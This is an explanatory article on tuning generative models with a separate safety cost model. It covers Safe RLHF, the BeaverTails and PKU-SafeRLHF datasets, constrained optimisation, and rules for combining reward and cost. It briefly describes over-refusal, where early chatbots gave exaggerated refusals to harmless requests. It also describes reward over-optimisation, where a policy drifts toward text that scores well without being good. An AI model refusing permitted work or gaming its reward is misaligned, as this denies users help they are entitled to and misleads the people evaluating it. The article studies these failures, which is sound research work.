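# Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness when tuning generative models with a separate safety cost

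## Why harm is scored separately from helpfulness

Preference tuning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to make answers more useful (helpfulness) and to stop a model from assisting with crimes or abusing people (harmlessness). These aims often call for the same answer, but sometimes for opposite ones. One family of methods deals with this by training two models to score responses. The reward model gives higher scores to more helpful responses, and the cost model gives higher scores to more harmful ones.

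Projects differ in what they count as harm. The rating instructions in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cover offensive or discriminatory responses, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and sensitive advice given without modesty or care. Other projects let raters decide what counts as harmful.

### How preference tuning works

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then runs on through governors, senators and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. They train the model to predict good responses to a set of prompts, piece by piece, after which it can follow instructions. A frozen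 copy of this model usually serves as the reference model, the starting point for later tuning.

Next come the pairwise judgments. The model produces two responses to one prompt and an annotator picks the better. To turn many such choices into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

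$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The reward model is a language model modified to output a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores can rank responses but have no natural zero, and adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

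In the last stage, the model being tuned, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so with too much of this training the policy can drift towards text that scores well without being good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for this at the AI company Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They tuned a policy using the first reward model and also scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored the policy higher than the second did.

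The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference model's. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the size of the charge. Its importance varies in practice: Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and thought that they might not have needed the penalty at all.

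Four names recur in work on this last stage.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy from scores on its own sampled responses and clips each update so that no single step goes far. It relies on a critic, an extra model that estimates the score to expect, so that the algorithm can credit a response for beating the estimate. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out, a developer must then keep the policy, reference model, reward model and critic running together.
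- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the scores of the group.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation: the best policy for the KL-penalised objective has a known form, so the reward for a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy on the pairs directly.
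- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) concerns which weights to train, and a developer can combine it with any of the other three. It freezes the original model and adds to chosen layers an adapter made of two thin matrices multiplied together. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million.

### Where the two qualities conflict

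This procedure does not define "better". *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) shows why that matters with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and says that the assistant gives no advice on illegal activities. The other starts to explain what is required, beginning with careful planning and patience. The second response is more helpful because it is more complete, better organised and closer to what the user asked for, but the refusal is more harmless. An annotator who must pick one overall winner has to decide which quality matters more, and the dataset records the choice without the reason. If the refusal wins, a reward model trained on that label gets no information about whether it won for being safe or for being a good answer.

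A year earlier, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had measured the conflict using two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The first round of collection produced about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm. A scorer trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other, ranking many of the pairs the wrong way round. Scorers trained on a mixture learned both qualities reasonably well, and larger ones did better. When the team raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

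A scorer trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels can still lose a good deal of safety. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is absent from the scorer's input, such as the reason behind a label. They trained three scorers on Anthropic's data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. Each test pair held one safe response and one harmful one. The helpfulness scorer preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness scorer in 3.7%, and the scorer trained on both sets of labels in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the combined scorer reached 68.2% accuracy, only slightly below the helpfulness scorer's 72.6%. The harmlessness scorer reached 49.5%, which is about chance and a milder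 failure than the one at Anthropic.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry scorer trained on a mix of helpfulness and harm labels ranks each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A jailbroken answer wins so many comparisons on helpfulness that its average can stay high even though it loses on harm. They note that separate scorers for the two qualities would be one solution, provided someone has recorded which quality each annotator was judging.

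More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found the same interference inside reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, they trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. The table gives the percentage of test items on which each kind of model chose correctly. XSTest is a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

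| Test items | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal correct | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests, refusal correct | 99.0 | 18.7 | 87.0 |
| XSTest, refusal correct | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, answer correct | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |

Neither single-quality scorer is usable alone, because one rewards refusing almost everything and the other rewards answering almost everything. The mixed scorer falls between them, and on dangerous requests it is wrong more often than right. Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons most active for each quality and found that about half were the same, against 30% expected by chance. They then copied the activity of these shared neurons from each single-quality scorer into the mixed one. The two transplants tended to push its choices in opposite directions on safety tests but had almost no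 effect on helpfulness tests. All of these models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and given Anthropic's findings on model size, the damage from mixing is probably less in a large scorer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to rise together in language, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robotics, which conflict. In its experiment, a model tuned with PPO on a helpfulness reward alone beat its starting point on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Adding a cost model, as in Safe RLHF, raised the figure to 76.5%. For most prompts, a clear and relevant answer is also a safe one. The two goals conflict mainly on requests like the serial killer's, where a helpful answer would itself be harmful.

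### From one score to a limit on harm

Using a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness can make a policy too cautious to be useful. Many of Anthropic's early chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt, and it is much easier to learn than a useful answer. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response, so the comparisons contained little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and remarked in passing that "harmlessness acts as a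 constraint on helpfulness" in many cases.

DeepMind separated the scorers later in 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and had 23 written rules, including a ban on threatening statements. Raters chose the best of several responses, and their choices were used to train a preference scorer. Raters were also given one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. These reports were used to train a second scorer, which estimates the probability that a rule was broken. During reinforcement learning, the team put the two scores on a common scale and added them. Training on preferences alone made raters like Sparrow's answers more, but Sparrow also broke more rules. Adding the rule scorer reduced violations, and the final system broke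 the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations.

Glaese and colleagues plotted their results as a Pareto front, the set of achievable balances in which neither helpfulness nor harmlessness can improve without lowering the other. A chatbot that refuses everything may sit at one end of the front, and one that answers everything at the other. Systems behind the front can still improve on both. Anthropic (2023) reported such a gain for *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method in which a model judges harmlessness by written principles. Crowdworkers found the result both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. A method improves the technique when it moves the front outward, rather than only changing the priority given to each quality by moving a model along the front.

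Adding two scores leaves open how much harm a given amount of help can buy. Meta's Llama 2, which also had two reward models, combined them by rule. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023 to treat harm as a constraint instead: make the policy as helpful as possible while keeping its expected cost under a safety limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem in what is now its standard form, here with d for the limit:

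$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

The first part is the familiar objective, and c is the cost model's score. Once the policy is comfortably under the limit, extra caution brings no benefit, which removes one of the pressures towards refusing everything. The weakness is that the constraint applies only to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it with many very safe answers and a few terrible ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every response, but used the average instead because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter version.

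To solve such a problem, a training algorithm combines reward and cost into a single score, r − λc, where the multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose the two scorers give the serial-killer instructions a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and give the refusal a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. When λ is 0, the instructions score higher, 3 to −1, but when λ is 1, the refusal does, 2 to −1. The order changes at a λ of about 0.57. For a request such as tips on staying healthy, a full answer and a refusal would both have a low cost, so the multiplier hardly matters and the full answer scores higher at either value of λ.

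The developer sets a limit on the average safety cost, and training finds the matching multiplier, so nobody has to guess it in advance. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact version of the procedure, which estimates the policy's average cost from sampled responses, increases the multiplier if that cost is over the limit, then makes one PPO update with the adjusted reward. When the cost is under the limit, the multiplier can fall again, though never below zero. The multiplier therefore differs from a preference weight, which a developer or user chooses directly to state how much each quality should count.

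A limit on harm needs a fixed point on the cost scale, and Bradley-Terry scores have none. Comparisons can show that one response is more harmful than another, but not whether either is acceptable. According to the conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024), this is why the standard formula was not enough for harm. *Safe RLHF* therefore also had annotators label each response safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to put the boundary at zero.

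## Collecting the judgments and training the two scoring models

Training a cost model with a meaningful zero requires people to judge whether a response is safe and which of two responses is worse. In 2023 a group at Peking University developed a way to collect both judgments, and used it for Safe RLHF and two public datasets. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first dataset, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor.

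### A safety label, then two rankings

The BeaverTails questions came from red-teaming data, including Anthropic's. The team kept only the opening question of each conversation. They then used Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gives both safe and harmful answers, to write several different responses to each question.

In the first stage, annotators read a question and its answer together and check them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm, and animal abuse. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A pair can be safe even when the question is hostile, because a good answer can remove the risk. For instance, if someone asks how to get rid of homeless people, an answer about affordable housing and mental health services may well make the pair safe.

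In the second stage, annotators see one question with all of its labelled answers and rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking covers quality, clarity and relevance but ignores danger, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank near the top for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking must place every safe answer above every unsafe one. Annotators can flag labels they think are wrong, and the researchers then look at those answers again.

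Because of that rule, the harmlessness rankings add information beyond the labels only when both answers have the same label. For example, two answers might both help with a burglary, but one gives much better instructions.

| Dataset | Labelled question–answer pairs | Distinct questions | Comparisons | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,207 | 7,774 | 30,144 | 14 |
| BeaverTails-330k | 333,963 | 16,851 | 361,903 | 14 |
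| PKU-SafeRLHF | about 265,000 | about 44,600 | about 166,800 | 19 |

The larger BeaverTails set has only 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs. Its total number of labelled pairs is higher because more than three people, on average, labelled each one. Its comparison count applies to helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

PKU-SafeRLHF keeps the two stages but adds five categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires the authorities or professionals to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and often affects whole groups. A language model wrote most of the questions from human examples, and more than 28 annotators labeled the data jointly with AI. The team also collected single combined judgments of which answer was better, so that others could compare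 combined and separate judgments.

### Who the annotators were and how often they agreed

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues recruited annotators through a local company. They tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgments they checked. Some people find it unnatural to call a dangerous answer helpful, so the team also wrote a guide explaining how the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings differ.

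To test whether separate questions are easier to answer, Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the first round of responses again, giving a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of these combined judgments, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they ranked the two separately. Their agreement with the researchers also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%.

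The improvement may not carry over to other data. In BeaverTails-330k, annotators who also ranked the qualities separately agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as the agreement rate for combined judgments in Safe RLHF. They agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time. People seem to find it easier to judge whether an answer is acceptable than which of two bad answers is worse.

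These rates also limit a scorer's measured accuracy. Suppose annotators are interchangeable and two of them agree 69% of the time. A scorer that always predicted the more popular choice would then match a single annotator on at most about 81% of comparisons. With 66.53% agreement, the limit is about 79%.

Agreement among annotators is also weak evidence that other people would make the same choices. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the 70 or so BeaverTails annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. That probably matters little for a question about making explosives, but it may matter more for controversial topics and politics, which is one of the 14 categories.

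Models trained on separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness have generally outperformed those trained on combined judgments. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 compared tuned models with the original Alpaca-7B. A model tuned on combined judgments won 65.07% of comparisons on helpfulness and 68.64% on harmlessness, while one tuned with separate reward and cost models won 85.57% and 82.57%. The gap was smaller when Ji and colleagues tuned three generations of Alpaca on the newer PKU-SafeRLHF data. Separate judgments raised the helpfulness win rate by three to six percentage points. They raised the harmlessness win rate by five to six points for the two newer models, but by only 0.4 points for the oldest.

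None of these experiments isolates the effect of the annotation. The models with combined judgments were trained with one scorer and ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas the others were trained with two scorers and a multiplier that changed during training. The results support the annotation and the training method together, and some of the gain may come from the training method.

### The reward loss and the cost loss

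Both scorers in Safe RLHF start from the pretrained LLaMA-7B. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through the standard Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the more helpful response, and y_l is the less helpful one. The loss is small when the more helpful response scores much higher and large when the less helpful one scores higher.

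The cost model uses the same formula on the harmlessness rankings, except that y_w now stands for the more harmful response. It then adds a classification term for the safety labels:

$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For a response with a cost of 2, the label adds 0.13 to the loss if the annotators called the response harmful and 2.13 if they called it harmless. In the second case, training pushes the cost down.

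The labels determine where zero falls on the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do, because raising every cost by the same large amount would put harmless responses on the wrong side of zero and sharply increase the loss. The comparisons rank the responses on each side of zero.

The classification term can look like a separate method added on to Bradley-Terry, but Dai and colleagues show that it follows from the same model. They imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Calling a response harmful then amounts to saying that it is more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that judgment as

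$$P(y \text{ beats } y_0) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

For a harmless response, y₀ wins the comparison, and this outcome has probability σ(−C(x,y)). The loss covers both cases with the single expression σ(s·C(x,y)). Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula uses only its score.

From the second round of training on, the team also penalized the square of each score, with a weight of 0.01, to keep scores from growing very large.

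### Accuracy over three rounds

In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the latest model, had people judge them, trained new scorers and tuned the model again. The last column of the table is for scorers trained on a balanced sample from all three rounds, which the team used for evaluation.

| Test accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
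| Reward model, ranking | 78.13 | 75.73 | 77.32 | 73.95 |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |

The ranking accuracies barely change over the three rounds. They are fairly close to the ceilings of about 81% and 79% that annotator disagreement implies, so a larger scoring model would probably be only slightly more accurate without more consistent judgments.

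The cost model's accuracy on the safety label fell by about ten points after the first round, probably because the task became harder. From the second round on, researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the latest model, and that model was already giving fewer obviously harmful answers. The later cost models gave about one response in seven a score with the wrong sign. In those rounds the team tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3, which left some room for such errors.

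Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using their cost model. A developer might consider a classifier if the labels matter so much, because it needs no comparisons, and DeepMind had used the rule scorer for Sparrow this way. Ji and colleagues give figures for a similar test on BeaverTails, using 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm. The percentages are win rates against Alpaca-7B.

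| Cost signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57 | 82.57 |
| Highest probability from the 14 classifiers | 74.00 | 64.50 |
| Average probability from the 14 classifiers | 69.43 | 59.07 |

The average did worst because an answer that certainly belongs to only one category would average just 1/14, or about 0.07. The number of categories also doesn't measure how bad an answer is, since an answer that fits one category can be worse than one that fits three.

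Using the highest probability avoids both problems but still did much worse than the cost model, probably because labels alone give the policy too little information. At the start of training, most of the policy's answers to a dangerous request may be unsafe, and a classifier that confidently labels them all unsafe gives them nearly the same score. A cost model trained on rankings gives a vague answer a lower cost than a detailed one, so reinforcement learning can move the policy toward safer answers.

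### The case against comparing harms

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* for dropping the comparisons, which they say can make a cost model score safe answers as unsafe. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a classifier as the cost model and a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.

The argument depends on how many comparisons there are. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k−1)/2 possible comparisons. With three responses there are three of each, but with five there are ten comparisons and only five labels. Suppose one answer is very safe, with a cost C₁ of −0.9, and another is slightly worse but still safe, with a cost C₂. The comparisons push C₂ up and away from C₁, while the labels push it down below zero. For N comparisons, Pandit and colleagues write the part of the loss that involves C₂ as

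$$L(C_2) = -N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - k \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

This is lowest where the two pressures balance:

$$\sigma(C_2) = \frac{N}{k} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{C_2 - C_1}}$$

Setting C₂ to 0.1 gives an N/k of about 2, which is the ratio for five responses. The second answer then has a positive cost, even though every annotator called it safe.

The example differs from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. Ten comparisons therefore have 20 label terms, not five. An answer that is the worst of five safe ones takes part in four comparisons, so four ranking terms push its cost up and four label terms push it down. If the other answers have a cost of −0.9, these terms balance when its cost is −0.45, which is still on the safe side.

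The example also holds C₁ fixed. In real training, the cost of the safer answer can fall too, which satisfies the comparison without raising the other answer's cost above zero. The example also uses five responses, which is more than usual, as three quarters of the questions in BeaverTails-30k had three. The argument is a reason to be careful with a loss that counts each label only once, but it does not prove that pairwise costs must fail.

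### Alarming words in harmless answers

The other complaint is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to an answer's wording than to its meaning. Pandit and colleagues ran it and their own classifier on the same answers. In the table, unsafe means a score above 0 for the cost model and above 0.5 for the classifier.

| Answer | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF classifier | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
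| Tells a novelist that a lock cannot be picked without tools | 0.80 | 0.05 | Safe |
| Refuses to help trick officials into giving up data | 0.70 | 0.35 | Safe |
| Explains how people make and detect deepfake videos | 0.72 | 0.01 | Safe |
| Explains how forensic laboratories detect poison | 0.60 | 0.02 | Safe |
| Suggests how characters in a dystopian story could get messages past surveillance | 0.84 | 0.99 | Unsafe |

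The second row is the most worrying because the answer is a refusal, but its description of the method as "dangerous and unethical" may have raised its cost. A policy trained on such scores could learn to refuse without explaining why.

The last row shows a problem with the replacement. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist harm, regardless of the user's stated or presumed intent. The answer about the dystopian story suggests secret codes, messages hidden in art, private networks and the Tor browser. A novelist could find most of this in a library, and people living under real surveillance might need it. The rule makes labels more consistent, but a cost model trained on them will penalise some useful answers, however capable it is. The team leaves modelling intent to future work.

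To build the classifier, the team took Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned for safe conversation, and trained its last six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the examples were jailbreaks or harmless answers that contained alarming words. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which penalises the classifier more when it gives the correct label less probability.

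The team reports 98% accuracy on a test set of only 48 examples. With one error in 48, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 89%. In a larger, more informative test, the team trained the same kind of classifier on the Safe RLHF data and compared it with the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples. The classifier got 97.0% right and the cost model 57.8%. The cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe.

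That result is hard to reconcile with the roughly 85% that Dai and colleagues reported for their later cost models. The two teams may have used different model versions, input formats or test data. The errors also all go in the same direction, as they would if the costs were uniformly too high. In that case, subtracting a constant might correct many of them. A model that could not tell safe answers from harmful ones would have made errors in both directions.

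More importantly, Pandit and colleagues found that training with a classifier produced a better policy. They kept the Safe RLHF training method and changed only the cost model. People judged 64.0% of the policy's answers safe with the Safe RLHF cost model and 75.3% with the classifier. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the share rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful also rose in both tests. Using the fixed penalty as well as the classifier raised the share of safe answers to 93.6% in the first test and 91.5% on JailbreakBench.

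This may not contradict the earlier finding that a classifier gives a weaker signal, because the experiments changed different things. The Peking University team built 14 separate classifiers for BeaverTails, while CS-RLHF uses one. That classifier started from a newer model with safety training and learned from examples chosen to cover jailbreaks. Better data and a better starting model could account for the whole improvement. Testing this would require training both kinds of cost model from the same starting point on the same responses, then tuning a policy with each. Until then, the evidence favours keeping the rankings and adding the kind of examples that Pandit and colleagues collected.

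### When rare harms are scored too low

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* raises the opposite objection to pairwise costs, arguing that they are too low for the worst outcomes. Its method, PbCRL, is meant to correct this.

A cost model trained on comparisons and safety labels can put every response in the right order and on the right side of zero, yet still give the wrong average cost. Suppose 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −1 and the other five have a true cost of 30. The average is 0.55, which is over a limit of zero. If the model scores those five answers at only 10, the average is −0.45 and the policy appears safe. The order and the labels are the same in both cases, so neither part of the Safe RLHF loss reliably corrects the mistake.

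PbCRL changes the label term for unsafe outcomes from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), where δ sets what the paper calls a dead zone. An unsafe outcome must now score well above δ, rather than well above zero, for its loss to be small. The paper proves that this gives unsafe outcomes higher costs than the ordinary loss would after the same amount of training, but these higher costs are not necessarily correct. In a simulated robot task, a δ of 1 worked well, but a δ of 2 made the policy too cautious.

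A second addition encourages the cost model to spread its scores out, since a policy learns slowly when all of its outputs cost nearly the same:

$$L_{\mathrm{SNR}} = -\zeta\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{H}$$

Var(C) is the variance of the costs in a batch, H measures how unpredictable the preference labels are, and ζ sets the strength of the term. The term has to be weak. When the researchers made ζ ten times their chosen value, the robot's final return (its total reward for the task) fell from 23.4 to 6.5.

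The cost model first learns from existing judgments. While the policy trains, people label small batches of its new outputs. The algorithm compares the share they call unsafe with the share the cost model scores above zero, and adjusts δ to bring the two closer together.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and cars, where the true cost is known. In one task, a robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, with a cost limit of 20. PbCRL finished with a true cost of 18.50, while a policy using costs learned as in Safe RLHF finished at 26.97. In a harder task with a limit of 40, the figures were 37.51 and 50.78. The difference was much smaller in three tasks that only limited a robot's speed, and in one of them the Safe RLHF-style policy also stayed within the limit.

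The researchers also included PbCRL in their language-model experiment, where they tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data. PbCRL won 82.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and was slightly ahead on helpfulness. The average costs were almost identical, at −3.03 and −2.97, and both were far below zero, so this experiment does not show whether PbCRL prevents a policy from breaking its cost limit unnoticed.

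The argument also may not carry over fully to text. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others, so a few runs have enormous costs, whereas a chatbot's answer gets one score at the end. Some answers are much worse than others, but annotators who only compare them do not say by how much. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF might help. PbCRL also assumes that human judgments contain no errors, which is a strong assumption when annotators disagree on a third of comparisons.

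### Checks before using a cost model

Most of the problems above would show up in a few inexpensive tests. Before training a policy on a cost model, a developer should:

- Have at least two people judge the same sample. If they often disagree, a very high test accuracy is suspicious and may mean that similar answers appear in both the training and test data. Keeping all the answers to a prompt on one side of the split helps to prevent this.
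- Count errors on safe and unsafe answers separately. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only 0.2% of safe answers, but it also caught only 5% of the unsafe ones. Their own classifier caught 94% and wrongly flagged 7.65%.
- Measure ranking accuracy on pairs with the same label. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer mostly test the classification again. For pairs in which both answers are safe, check that both costs are below zero, which is a direct test of the failure that CS-RLHF predicts.
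- Include refusals, fiction and educational answers with alarming words, as well as harmful answers in mild language. Over-refusal benchmarks can supply some of the harmless prompts.
- Use enough examples to tell a good model from a mediocre one. A few dozen are not enough, especially if the developer wants separate results for each kind of harm.
- Repeat the tests on new answers from the policy as it trains, and compare the share of answers above zero with the share that people call unsafe. In the robot task with a limit of 20, PbCRL without new labels finished at 22.70, over the limit, and with them it finished at 18.50.

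## Combining the two scores by weights, gates and products

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a developer with a reward model and a cost model must choose a rule for combining the two scores. The simplest approach is to pick a rule before training and keep it fixed.

### The weighted sum

The most basic rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward:

$$R_v(x,y) = R(x,y) - v\,C(x,y)$$

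Here v is a preference weight. In the serial-killer example, the refusal (reward −1, cost −3) beats the instructions (reward 3, cost 4) once v exceeds about 0.57. More generally, when an answer costs more than a refusal, the refusal wins if

$$v > \frac{R_{\text{answer}} - R_{\text{refusal}}}{C_{\text{answer}} - C_{\text{refusal}}}$$

Now suppose a novelist asks a harmless question about picking locks. The full answer again has a reward of 3, but alarming words lead the cost model to give it a cost of 1. If the refusal has the same scores as before, the threshold is 4/4 = 1, and the policy starts to refuse once v exceeds it.

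| v | Harmful instructions | Harmless answer with the wrong cost | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Only a v between 0.57 and 1 works for both requests. If the cost model had given the harmless answer a cost of −2, the upper end would have been 4, so one scoring error removes most of the usable range. A weight that suits one model may also fail on a more capable one. If the harmful instructions were better written and had a reward of 6, the refusal would need a v above 1, and no single weight would work for both requests.

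The KL penalty makes the switch less abrupt. Under the penalised objective, the best policy's odds of answering rather than refusing equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the answer's combined score minus the refusal's. When β is 0.1, a Δ of 0.5 still multiplies the odds by about 148. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and found that the low and high ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness too much at the expense of the other.

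*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a sum lets a gain in helpfulness offset a safety violation that should be non-negotiable. When v is 0.8, for example, an extra 3.2 points of reward fully offset a cost of 4.

### Llama 2's gate

Meta's rule for its 2023 chatbot had no weight. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta trained one scorer for helpfulness and one for safety, with higher safety scores for safer responses. It also tagged the training prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The score for PPO was then

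$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold really were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. The tags therefore mattered a great deal, because an unsafe response to an untagged prompt could often keep its full helpfulness score.

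Before using the result, Meta converted it from a 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one with the logit function. It then whitened the score, which normally means rescaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This made training more stable and kept the score in proportion to the KL penalty.

On tagged prompts, the gate ignores helpfulness, so a response can't make up for harm by being helpful. But this also means that a curt refusal and a careful explanation of the risks of mixing two medicines get the same score whenever the safety scorer rates them equally. The gate also makes the combined score jump at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness of 0.9 gets about −1.8 before whitening if its safety score is 0.14, but about 2.2 if its safety score is 0.16. A safety scorer is unlikely to be accurate enough for the difference between 0.14 and 0.16 to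 be meaningful.

### Fitting the sum to written rules

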